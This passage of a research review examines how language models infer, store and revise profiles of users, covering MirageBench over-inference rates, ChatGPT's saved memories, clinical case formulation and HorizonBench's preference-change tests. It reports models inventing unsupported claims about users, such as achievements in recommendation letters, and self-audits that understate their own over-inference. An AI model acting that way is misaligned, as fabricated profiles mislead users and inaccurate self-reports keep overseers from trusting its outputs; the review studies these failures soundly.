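Five novice counsellors rated GPT-4o's formulations much more highly, giving them an average of 4.2 for coherence, comprehensiveness and complexity. When the counsellors revised their own drafts with GPT-4o's help, supervisors rated the new versions as more comprehensive and coherent, but not significantly more complex or specific to the client. No group revised its drafts without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt.

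If trainee counsellors are this much easier to please than their supervisors, an ordinary user's approval of a profile is probably not a strict test of its quality.

### Newer models

The most recent model in these comparisons appears to be Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, and no one seems to have published a test of formulations by the models of late 2026. The low scores above are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but research on similar tasks gives some indication.

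Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, compared models with 108 clinicians at rating psychiatric symptoms in three interviews. According to idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 72% accuracy, which was within the clinicians' range. The models had only transcripts, while the clinicians could watch the recordings. However, most of the clinicians were early in their careers. This is good evidence that newer models can describe a patient's symptoms, which is a separate task from explaining them.

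*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compares the treatments that 41 models recommend when the same clinical information comes from a clinician, a caregiver or the person concerned. Recommendations differed with the speaker, and many models gave clinicians a professional consultation but gave lay users simpler, more hedged advice. Formulations might vary in the same way. Tan and colleagues introduced themselves to every model as a psychologist with a client, so their results may not apply when Marta tells an assistant about her own panic.

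### What the designs leave untested

In most of these studies, someone else had already done the interviewing. The Leicestershire doctors and GPT-3.5 Turbo received a full history taken by a psychiatrist who had asked the right questions and left out what didn't matter. An assistant building a user model has only what the user happens to mention, and may have no good reason to ask for more.

Even a model that can ask questions misses things. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a small Gemini model to interview psychiatric patients. Psychiatrists played the patients and held back important facts until the model had built some rapport and asked about them. Training raised the median length of an interview from 8 turns to 60. Independent psychiatrists judged the model's list of possible diagnoses appropriate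 in 33% of interviews before training and 68% after. In separate simulated interviews, the trained model still omitted at least one critical question 60.6% of the time. The model's task was to produce a diagnosis and a plan, not a formulation, but a formulation based on the same interviews would have the same gaps, and a rater who saw only the formulation would have no way to notice them.

The models also wrote each formulation once, from a fixed set of material, and no researcher later gave them a new fact that contradicted it. Ong and colleagues produced a network for every session, but each came from that session alone. One client's network for session 6 was largely about playing games on her phone, apparently because she and her therapist had discussed it that day. A clinician would have had to decide whether the games changed the existing explanation or were a minor addition to it. *PsychiatryBench*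 (2025), a set of 5,188 test questions, gives some reason for concern. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had particular trouble with tasks that followed a patient over several turns.

Nobody has checked a model's formulation against what the person went on to do. This is impossible with invented patients. Kim and colleagues had real clients but only asked for their opinions of the reports, within a week of sending them. Ong and colleagues came closest, because their six clients had also completed regular surveys during treatment. They found two clients' networks broadly consistent with the surveys and case descriptions, but they were comparing the networks with results they already had. They argue that the most important test is whether the networks improve treatment, which they haven't yet tested.

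A researcher could use the same data for a stricter test of accuracy. In one client's network for session 6, fear of rejection was linked to a need for control. If that link is real, his need for control should have risen on the days when he most feared rejection. The researcher could write down that prediction before opening the later surveys.

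## How much of what models say about a user rests on evidence?

An assistant often has to personalise a reply from a few passing remarks, and it may guess the rest. Over-inference means making claims about a user that the available evidence does not support. Researchers have looked for it in models' replies and in ChatGPT's saved notes, and their results seem to conflict. About 42% of the claims in the replies lacked support, but 84% of the saved notes were reportedly grounded in what users had typed.

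### Three facts and six requests

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured over-inference with a benchmark called MirageBench. Each of its 150 simulated users has a profile of 15 attributes, such as job, hobbies, diet and living situation, but the model being tested receives only three facts, phrased as the user might mention them in a chat. One user works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee.

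Fifty of the users fit a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Another fifty defy one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The remaining fifty are neutral.

The model answers six requests for every user. It writes a dating profile, plans a weekend in an unfamiliar city, writes a letter of recommendation, chooses a $100 birthday present, describes the user's home and says what stresses the user most. Its instructions are to be specific and personalised.

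Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acts as the judge. It lists every claim that a reply makes about the user and puts each into one of four classes:

- **Grounded** claims restate what the user said, for example that the engineer enjoys rock climbing.
- **Reasonable** claims go one common-sense step further. Someone who mentions watching anime until 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- **Stereotype** claims rely on a group the user belongs to, for example that a software engineer's apartment has a modern, functional design.
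- **Fabricated** claims have no basis in the facts, for example that a climber with a cat wants to meet someone equally adventurous.

Grounded claims are descriptive, and the other three classes go beyond what the user said. Only the last two count as over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims

Suppose a reply contains 20 claims, of which 5 are grounded, 7 reasonable, 2 stereotypes and 6 fabricated. The stereotypes and fabricated claims give it an over-inference rate of 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. A guess that happens to match the hidden profile still counts as fabricated. This is the right rule, because the guess had no evidence behind it. Likewise, the psychologist who said Marta had a critical parent had no grounds for saying so, even if it later turned out to be true.

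To check the judge, one person classified 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was .863 across the four classes and .900 on whether a claim was an over-inference. The person was slightly stricter, rejecting 14 of the 200 claims the judge had accepted and accepting 6 of the 200 it had rejected. The judge had labelled all 14 "reasonable". Applying the person's verdicts to the whole benchmark would raise the average over-inference rate by about four percentage points.

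This agreement is high, but it shows only that a person and a model can apply the same rules in the same way. The judge also comes from the same developer as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate of over-inference. Sun and colleagues have not yet repeated the scoring with a judge from another company.

### What the models claimed

Twelve models made 143,616 claims between them. Their over-inference rates averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On average, about 26% of a model's claims were grounded and another third were reasonable. Fabrications (31%) were about three times as common as stereotypes (10.5%).

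The rate has improved a little with newer models, falling from 45.1% for OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini (2024) to 37.6% for its small GPT-5.4-nano (2026). The strongest models of late 2026 came out after these tests, so their rates may be lower still.

The request mattered more than the model:

| Request | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
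| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Plan for a weekend away | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday present | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

Sun and colleagues' summary gives the range as 27% to 59%, though the highest figure in their table is slightly below 59%. A model choosing a present for the climber can use the stated hobby and suggest a chalk bag, but none of the three facts helps it describe the climber's living room.

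Models also over-inferred more about stereotypical users (44.8% of claims) than about counter-stereotypical ones (37.0%), and all 12 models showed this gap. The rate for neutral users was 43.9%, close to that for stereotypical users. Stereotype claims accounted for about 5 of the gap's 7.8 percentage points, so models seem to have fewer ready-made assumptions about someone like a teacher who knits scarves and deadlifts 500 pounds. Unusual facts may also give models more to write about, which would reduce padding.

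The lower rate doesn't mean that models serve unusual people better. Unsupported assumptions tend to be false for the benchmark's counter-stereotypical users, while an unsupported assumption about a stereotypical nurse, for example, has a fair chance of being true.

### Does the benchmark force models to invent?

If a user asks a model what it thinks their apartment looks like, it seems unfair to penalise the model for guessing, especially since the four classes don't record whether it said it was guessing. The scoring can be even stricter. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary and the reply implies that they are planning a weekend trip, the judge counts this as fabricated because none of the three facts mentions travel.

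Sun and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a real system has no privileged access to a user's intentions. This is unconvincing, because the user typed the request too, and it is fairly good evidence that the user is thinking about a trip. They do concede that the rates are an upper bound for requests that presuppose facts about the user.

The two requests that demand the most invention, the apartment descriptions and the letters of recommendation, account for only part of the result. In a rough calculation from the published counts, over-inferences fall from 42% of claims to 37% without the apartment descriptions, and to 34% without the letters as well. Even for the birthday present, where the facts are most useful, 27% of the claims lacked support. That figure is probably a better guide to everyday personalisation than 42%, although an assistant that had a longer history with the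 user would have more than three facts to draw on.

The excuse for the apartment shouldn't apply to the letter of recommendation. Such letters normally describe achievements, and the user asked for a convincing one, so a model has some reason to write that the user mentored junior colleagues. But the user may send the letter to an employer, and the model could have left a blank for a real achievement or asked the user for one.

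Models did far better when asked directly for inferences. Sun and colleagues also gave each model the three facts and asked it to list every claim it could reasonably infer, with its reasoning. The judge rated between 0.7% and 4.6% of these claims incorrect. The comparison with 42% is loose, because that figure counts unsupported claims, which may still be correct, and because this prompt asked only for reasonable inferences. Still, it suggests that models often over-infer because of what they are asked to write, even when they could tell a sound inference from a guess.

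### Can a model check its own claims?

If so, the obvious safeguard would be to have the model review its reply before any of it reaches the user or is saved to memory. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing each model its own replies in a separate turn and asking it to sort the claims in them into the same four classes.

| Model | Over-inference by its own audit | Over-inference by the judge |
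|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Across all 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to show more of it. The rank correlation was −.60, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −.90 to .06, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Excluding two small, older models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, weakens the correlation to about −.33, based on the published figures.

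The most likely explanation is that some models label more strictly than others. Qwen3-8B labels nearly everything it wrote as reasonable, while Kimi K2.5 readily labels its own guesses as over-inference. The models also divided their replies into claims differently from the judge. GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims per reply when auditing itself, but the judge found 12 in the same replies. A company therefore shouldn't choose a model because it reports little over-inference, though the evidence is also too weak to justify choosing one because it reports a lot.

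Self-audits were more useful for comparing replies by the same model. Each comparison paired a reply that the judge placed above the model's median for over-inference with one it placed below. The self-audit gave the worse reply the higher over-inference rate in 58% of pairs for Qwen3-8B, the lowest figure, and 83% for Qwen3.6-plus, the highest. Eight of the 12 models reached at least 75%, while guessing would give 50%. A developer could use such an audit to choose which replies to review, provided the threshold suits the model.

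### Real conversations are harder

Simulated users clearly state facts about themselves, but real ChatGPT users also paste in other people's documents, write fiction and ask questions on behalf of their children. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested how much this difference matters when a model extracts a user's profile from past conversations.

The conversations included real ones from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and synthetic ones from three research datasets. Llama 3.3 70B read each user's history and listed stable attributes, such as being a Java developer or preferring bullet points. Three people then judged 1,983 attributes for 77 users, 47 of them real. For each attribute, they read the conversation and decided whether the claim made sense, might make sense or didn't make sense.

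Compared with the synthetic conversations, an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations were problematic. Altogether, 1,225 of the 1,983 attributes were judged uncertain or wrong, apparently by at least one of the three people.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the doubtful attributes by what had gone wrong:

| Problem | Share of doubtful attributes |
|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation from narrow or one-off evidence | 53.9% |
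| Missing evidence | 20.3% |
| Confusing the content of a task with the user | 16.1% |
| Attribute that makes no sense outside its original task | 6.0% |
| Other | 3.7% |

Llama overgeneralised when it inferred the attribute "is learning French" from a single translation request. The user might have been reading a menu. Task confusion is a different kind of mistake. In one example, a user was described as having five years of marketing experience, a detail that came from a prompt for a fictional cover letter. A search for supporting text would find this detail, because the words are in the conversation.

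The 53.9% figure is partly an inference, because the annotators gave verdicts without reasons and GPT-5.4 had to work out why a careful person might have objected. Its instructions also called overgeneralisation one of two "especially important" categories, which may have drawn borderline cases into it. Overgeneralisation is probably still the most common problem, since it leads the next one by more than 30 percentage points, but the exact share deserves little weight.

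The annotators also didn't agree closely with one another about which attributes were problematic. Their average kappa was .314, far below the .863 between the person and the judge in MirageBench. Checking a claim against three short facts using four defined classes is fairly easy. When readers have a long history and must decide whether a claim "makes sense", they will disagree about whether somebody who asks for a translation is learning the language. The user could often have settled the question, but Zhang and colleagues knew users only by a scrambled internet address and had no way to ask them.

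The prompt also contributed to some of the errors. It instructed Llama to be exhaustive and to include implied attributes with a lower confidence score. Zhang and colleagues discarded only attributes that scored below 0.4, so one user's profile included "May not be aware of recent news or updates about Tina Turner". A newer model with a more cautious prompt would presumably do better.

### Checking and revising the profile

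Zhang and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' judgments to flag doubtful attributes before a system used them. It caught 93% of the attributes that people had found problematic, but about 41% of its warnings were false alarms. GPT-5.4, given the annotators' instructions, caught only 48%. When the prompt listed the typical errors, it caught 97%, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms.

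False alarms matter less here than missed errors, because a flagged attribute goes back to the model that extracted it, which can keep, soften or remove it. In a trial with 250 attributes, this step raised the share of attributes that people accepted from 58% to above 90%.

That is a large improvement for a check that takes little effort. But people accept weaker claims more readily. If the system changes "is learning French" to "has asked for a French translation", everyone will accept it, because the claim now describes what the user did instead of drawing an inference from it. This is usually the right correction. If the system changes the claim to "is interested in languages", people may accept that too, for the same reason that Forer's students accepted their horoscopes. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each kind of revision occurred or how many attributes survived, so we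 can't tell from the trial how informative the corrected profiles were.

### What ChatGPT saved about real people

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied memories that ChatGPT had saved. Eighty people, mostly in the United States and Europe, obtained their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them.

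Only 4% of the memories followed a message that contained a request such as "remember" or "store". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a request that the researchers could detect. Two larger analyses found much the same, although they may share some data, since both used about 1,200 donated histories:

- Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched for requests in several languages, allowing for misspellings, and found none behind more than 95% of the entries.
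- Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 people and found signs of a request for 0.6%.

These figures show who decides what goes into the notes, but they aren't evidence that the notes are wrong. An assistant can record something accurately without being asked to.

Dash and colleagues also found psychological content in 52% of the ChatGPT memories. Such a memory may only restate what the user said, because the category includes any preference, wish or goal. Of the psychological memories, 73% contained one of these. The psychological memories include a note that someone wants to improve their self-regulation and a record of a user comparing their own hair to a basket of bananas. Some entries do resemble a formulation, such as a note that the user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. Garimella judged about 65% of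 memories to be mundane preferences and facts about work.

### What the 84% measures

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in the user's context. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's history.

Matching words is a weak test of support. A long history contains most common words, so even a false memory would share many words with it. The history in this comparison also included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written about the same user, so one memory could match another. When Dash and colleagues compared each memory with only the user's messages in that conversation, the average fell to 63%. It was 47% when they used only the message that triggered the memory.

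A note can also keep the user's words but lose their meaning. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory tends to turn temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. If Marta types that she has slept badly this week because of a deadline and the note says "sleeps badly", it uses her words but makes a temporary problem sound lasting. Careful wording can preserve a user's uncertainty. In one of Garimella's examples, the memory recorded that a user believed they might have antisocial personality disorder, which is much safer than recording that they had it.

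In the same study, Dash and colleagues got a better measure by having GPT-4o rate how well the history supported each memory. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Two researchers checked 50 of these cases and agreed with its ratings about 94% of the time. When GPT-4o saw only the current conversation, its average rating fell from 4.25 to 4.11 out of 5, so the earlier memories probably didn't inflate this result much.

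One weakly supported note was "User likes Nirvana". The user had asked for bands like Nirvana, so the note is probably true, though the user could have been making a playlist for somebody else. Other notes may have got low ratings unfairly because the evidence was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't access.

### Why both results can be right

The 84% and the 42% are shares of different things, so they can add up to more than 100%. GPT-4o's ratings are much closer to MirageBench's classes, although the two scales match only roughly.

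| Support for the claim | Claims in MirageBench replies | Saved ChatGPT memories |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 25.9% | 77% |
| Sensible inference | 32.5% | 14% |
| Weak or no support | 41.6% | 9% |

The gap is still large, and most of it probably comes from the difference between saving a note and writing a reply. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps by which a system can build a picture of a user. The system first extracts facts from the user's messages (memory). It may then draw conclusions from those facts that the user never stated (inference). ChatGPT's saved notes mostly come from the first step. MirageBench gives a model the facts and tests what it adds.

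Suppose an assistant has saved three notes about Marta: she is an accountant, she presents figures to clients and she likes short replies. All three restate what she typed. She then asks for a paragraph about herself for her firm's website. The assistant writes ten claims, and four of them, including that she thrives under pressure, have no support. So 40% of the claims in the reply are over-inferences, even though every saved note is grounded.

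The evidence differed as well. ChatGPT could pick remarks worth saving from whole conversations, or save nothing, while the models in MirageBench had three facts and had to write a full reply about the user every time.

A test of final answers alone would miss this distinction, so *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for memory systems, separately scores whether a system extracts the right memories, updates them correctly and answers questions from them. If an assistant wrongly tells Marta's colleague that she loves public speaking, the separate scores can show whether the error was already in the notes or arose when the assistant wrote its answer.

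Errors can also pass from replies into the notes. If the assistant writes that Marta thrives under pressure, a process that later reads the chat might save that as a fact. *HaluMem* tests for this in some of its simulated conversations, where the assistant mentions something false about the user and the user doesn't respond to it. The benchmark counts how often the memory system leaves the false claim out. In a small pilot of MirageBench, models' stored inferences tended to accumulate over eight rounds of conversation.

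The low error rate for saved notes may not apply to the memory that ChatGPT uses now. Dash and colleagues studied short notes saved during a chat, whereas the newer background process has more opportunity to generalise. Willison's 2025 profile, which described what he "always expects", was already more like the inferences in MirageBench than like a saved note. No one seems to have rated how well the evidence supports the claims in a large sample of these profiles.

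### The clinical comparison

Clinicians agree with each other less as their claims become more inferential, as the 115 practitioners in *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation* did. Research on user models shows a similar pattern in how well evidence supports what a model says. Support is strongest for notes that restate a remark, weaker for stable traits that the model extracts from a history, and weakest for replies in which it must supply details of its own. These results come from different studies of different models, so the order is suggestive at most. The clinical studies also mostly measured agreement between clinicians, while the user-model studies measured support from evidence.

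Models also go wrong on different things than clinicians do. Clinicians struggle with things that nobody can observe, such as a fear of contempt. The models' worst result in MirageBench was on the request about apartments, where their main failing was to supply ordinary facts that they had no way of knowing, though any visitor could check the lighting and the furniture. Marta's psychologist would never describe her flat without having seen it or heard about it.

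The request closest to a case formulation asks what stresses the user most, and its over-inference rate was about average, at 39.8%. That rate may be an underestimate. A claim that a software engineer worries about deadlines sounds like common sense, so the judge may well have accepted it as one reasonable step from the evidence, whereas a psychologist would want to know whether the engineer had ever mentioned a deadline. The "reasonable" class is as lenient as the clinical scales that give credit for any plausible mechanism, and it was also where the human annotator most often overruled the judge.

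Perry and colleagues had clinicians list the evidence for every assertion in a formulation. Sun and colleagues recommend a similar remedy for memory systems, which is to label each item as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence. They haven't tested whether these labels reduce over-inference, but the labels would at least make it visible. In Marta's profile, "presents figures to clients" could link to the message in which she said so. "Worries about being judged" would need a link to the remarks that suggested it, and if the system couldn't find any, it should delete the entry.

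## Do models revise their picture of a user when the facts change?

Suppose Marta mentions to her assistant in September that she has moved to internal audit and no longer meets clients, but doesn't say what help she now wants. To revise its picture of her properly, the assistant has to notice that the remark counts against entries such as "presents figures to clients". It has to weigh the remark, since a permanent move is stronger evidence than a month without meetings. It then has to change whatever depended on the old entry, such as the assumption that she wants help with slides. It should keep the other entries, because Marta is still an accountant and still likes short replies.

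An assistant commits a belief-update failure when it acts on a user's earlier preference or situation after later evidence has superseded it, for example by still offering tips for client meetings to someone who no longer has them. The opposite fault is changing an entry that nothing has contradicted. A fair test has to check for both, because an assistant whose memory never changed would avoid the second fault entirely.

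### Clinicians' first impressions

Paul Meehl reported in *The Cognitive Activity of the Clinician* (1960) that therapists' descriptions of their patients had largely settled by the second to fourth hour of therapy and changed little over the next 20 hours. An early description may be right, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But therapists overlook signs that a treatment is failing. In a 2005 study, Hannan, Lambert and colleagues asked therapists at a university counselling centre to predict which of 550 clients would finish therapy worse off. Forty clients did, but the therapists named only three clients and were right about one.

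Many services now measure progress at every session to correct this. The patient fills in a short questionnaire, and software warns the therapist if the scores fall behind the usual course of recovery. De Jong and colleagues pooled 58 studies of such feedback in 2021 and found a small benefit for symptoms (*d* = 0.15). The effect may be small partly because, after a warning, the therapist still has to work out whether the formulation is wrong and, if so, which claim in it is mistaken.

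An assistant has no such questionnaire and must pick up changes from whatever the user happens to mention.

### How HorizonBench hides a change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026; November 2026 version) tests whether models revise their picture of a user when the user's preferences change. It has 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 4,300 turns. Real chat logs can't show when or why a preference changed, so the researchers' software first decides what a user wants and when that changes, and a language model then writes conversations to match.

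Each life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. When it does, a short conversation mentions the event without stating the new preferences. They may appear in later conversations, but in some histories the event is the only evidence of them.

The model being tested reads the whole history and chooses which of five replies would suit the user best. Of the 4,245 questions, 2,484 concern a preference that has changed, and the other 1,761 concern one that hasn't. If the user had expressed the old preference, one of the wrong replies matches it, so a model that remembers the user but fails to update has an obvious wrong answer to pick.

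One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, just after a breakup, she asks the assistant to listen rather than lecture. It answers with an image of artisans restoring a temple mural, and she asks for more like it. The software records that she prefers emotional support as stories. Over the autumn her restaurant burns down, the community rebuilds it, and she wins a national award. By November the software has changed her recorded preference from stories to a step-by-step plan.

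In December she is due to debate a rezoning vote on live radio. After some preparation she writes that she is still shaky and wants "a confidence jolt". The five replies are:

- a story in which she walks to City Hall at dawn (her old preference)
- three steps for the next day, which she should write on a card and rehearse (the correct answer)
- a series of questions to reflect on
- quick tips, such as keeping water nearby
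- sympathy, and an invitation to breathe together

The example is less clear-cut than its label suggests. Mei Ling asked for stories during a breakup, but she could want a plan the night before a debate even if her preferences hadn't changed. A model could therefore get this right by applying her preference for stories only to the breakup. The quick tips also seem a reasonable answer to her request.

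### What the models chose

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would match the user's old preference. Every model exceeded that figure, and the average was 29.2% (95% confidence interval 26.9 to 31.4).

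The excess is small, and it came mostly from one set of questions:

| Model that wrote the conversations | Questions | Errors that chose the old preference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 981 | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% |

On more than three-quarters of the questions, the models picked the old preference about as often as they would by guessing evenly among the wrong replies. Something about o3's conversations or answer options made the models more likely to pick the old preference, and the headline result depends heavily on this effect.

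The models also did badly when nothing had changed, averaging 27.9% on unchanged preferences and 25.1% on changed ones. Every model scored lower on changed preferences, which is decent evidence that change adds some difficulty, but most of the errors must have another cause. The models often failed to work out what the user wanted in the first place.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain why the models favor the old preference. In a variant with shorter histories, the models were asked about a preference within two weeks of the user last expressing it. Their accuracy on unchanged preferences rose slightly, but 47.7% of their errors on changed preferences now came from choosing the old one.

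### The effect of keeping only hard questions

Li and colleagues gave each candidate question to five models without the history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. Of the 45,006 candidates, 9.4% met this test. If the models had guessed independently, all five would have been wrong about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so the replies or the situation must often have given the answer away.

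This filter makes sense, because predicting the preferences of someone who wants what anyone would want in the same situation hardly requires a user model. But it leaves questions on which the obvious reply is wrong, so a model can do worse than chance. When the researchers accepted questions that only three of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The 52.8% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an assistant gets a real user's preferences right. The belief-update failure persisted on the easier set, where models chose the old preference in 54.3% of their errors.

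The subject matter also limits how far the scores apply to an assistant like Marta's. Li and colleagues based the mix of conversations on how people use companion chatbots, and about three-quarters of them involve emotional support, shared storytelling or romance.

### One sentence stating the change

The most informative experiment tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. The researchers cut each history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the event, and any that later expressed the new preference. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user says that the preference has changed and states the new one.

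| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant from the history didn't help, so its length was not the problem. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that didn't name the new preference worked almost as well, so the models probably weren't just matching words.

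These results are stronger evidence of belief-update failure than the 29.2%. With only the relevant conversations to read, GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference on 76 of the 200 questions, about half of its errors. Gemini 4 Argon did so on 47, more than half of its errors. But GPT-6 Astra still missed half the questions after the user had stated the answer, so some of the difficulty comes from matching a reply to a known preference, perhaps because the filter had kept the cases where the matching reply looks wrong for the situation.

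The bottom row matters most for products that keep a user profile. In that test, both models wrote up to 400 words of notes about the user, with an instruction to record any preference that had changed and why, and then answered from the notes. Both did worse than when they read the conversations directly. If a model misses a change when writing the notes, it also leaves out evidence that might have let a later reader catch it.

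Retrieval does no better, because it searches for passages that resemble the question, and a conversation about a restaurant fire doesn't resemble a question about pep talks. One standard search method found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size.

### Would it be better to ask?

After a life event, a user's new preference is often uncertain. Someone who becomes a chief executive might want blunter advice, or might want long philosophical discussions more than ever. A good assistant might ask the user, but HorizonBench gives no credit for asking.

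Li and colleagues checked whether people could infer the new preference. For 60 questions, three annotators read the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had written about the event. The majority chose the intended answer 86.7% of the time, and 83.3% of the time when the event was the only evidence. So the answer usually follows from the event. But the annotators had an easier job than the models, because they knew which preference was in question and which event to consider, and the task hinted that something had changed.

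With the full history, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra 33.3% on the 42 questions where all three annotators chose the intended answer. Uncertainty about the new preference may explain many of Gemini's errors, but it can't explain most of GPT-6 Astra's.

Li and colleagues also collected data that help show how often an assistant should expect a user's preferences to change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys. Each time, they described something new they planned to do in the next fortnight and rated six of their preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of 470 events, 17.5% met this definition (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9).

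The 17.5% figure depends heavily on the definition. It would be 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with four. Ratings also vary when nothing has happened. Li and colleagues excluded cancelled and delayed events, although a comparison with them would have shown how much of the 17.5% was due to this variation. The sample was also unusual, since nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

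Taken at face value, the study supports caution about revising. In the events that counted, an average of 2.6 of the six preferences changed, so any one preference had roughly an 8% chance of a large change (0.175 × 2.6 ÷ 6). An assistant that kept its picture of the user after hearing about a typical new experience would usually be right. In HorizonBench, by contrast, a language model invented each preference-changing event specifically to justify the change.

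This suggests that an assistant should ask the user when the event is clearly relevant to the preference and the possible replies differ a lot. Mei Ling's assistant could have asked, in one short message, whether she wanted a plan or a pep talk. Asking after every event would soon become tiresome, and about nine times in ten the user would say that little had changed.

### Why an old answer can win

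Models sometimes give outdated answers even when the user has stated the change outright. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models a series of updates to the same fact and then asked for the current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made 333 errors on a simple version of this test, and 331 of them were earlier values of the fact. It had no trouble with equally long texts that contained no updates.

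Qwen's internal activity still contained the current value when it gave an outdated answer. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read that activity at the moment Qwen answered, and in these cases the classifier assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%. But Qwen's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one, gave more weight to the outdated values. Several outdated values can together receive more attention than the one current value. When the researchers redirected attention towards the current value, they corrected most of these errors.

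Mentioning a user's old preference can lead a model to use it again, even when the user says it no longer applies. In one example, the user says that visual learning suits them, later says that they prefer reading, and then mentions that visual learning was an earlier choice and is no longer current. Qwen answered "visual". When the researchers moved this kind of reminder closer to the question, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers with the reminder in either position.

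Stronger models handle simple stated updates well. GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions correctly when each fact had 256 outdated values. Stronger models struggle when they must reconstruct the current state from many dependent steps. On questions about long warehouse and software logs, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 9 of 40 correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Few users' lives resemble these logs, so for a good current model, the harder problem in personalisation is probably recognising changes that nobody states.

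Guo and colleagues also found that a test's format can hide how often a model relies on a user's outdated preferences. On another benchmark, 82.1% of Qwen's wrong answers matched the user's old preferences when it answered freely, compared with 29.4% when it chose from a list, though its overall accuracy was nearly the same. HorizonBench uses a list, so it may understate the problem.

### Profiles that only grow

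In MirageBench's small pilot on memory, Sun and colleagues gave each of the 12 models three facts about a user and then eight more messages. The model updated a structured profile after each message.

Most of the profiles grew steadily. GPT-5.5 averaged 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15.5 to 104.5. The five fastest-growing profiles lost between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-8B, dropped 70% to 82% of their entries each round, which is closer to starting again than to revising.

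The researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. In their example, GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". This is a weak contradiction, since the user might have visited cities for work.

The pilot had only two simulated users, and the prompt told models not to remove earlier entries unless the new message directly contradicted them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction made entries accumulate. It doesn't fully explain why no model withdrew anything, since it allowed for contradictions, but two users and eight messages may have offered few clear ones. The differences between models are more informative because all of them had the same prompt.

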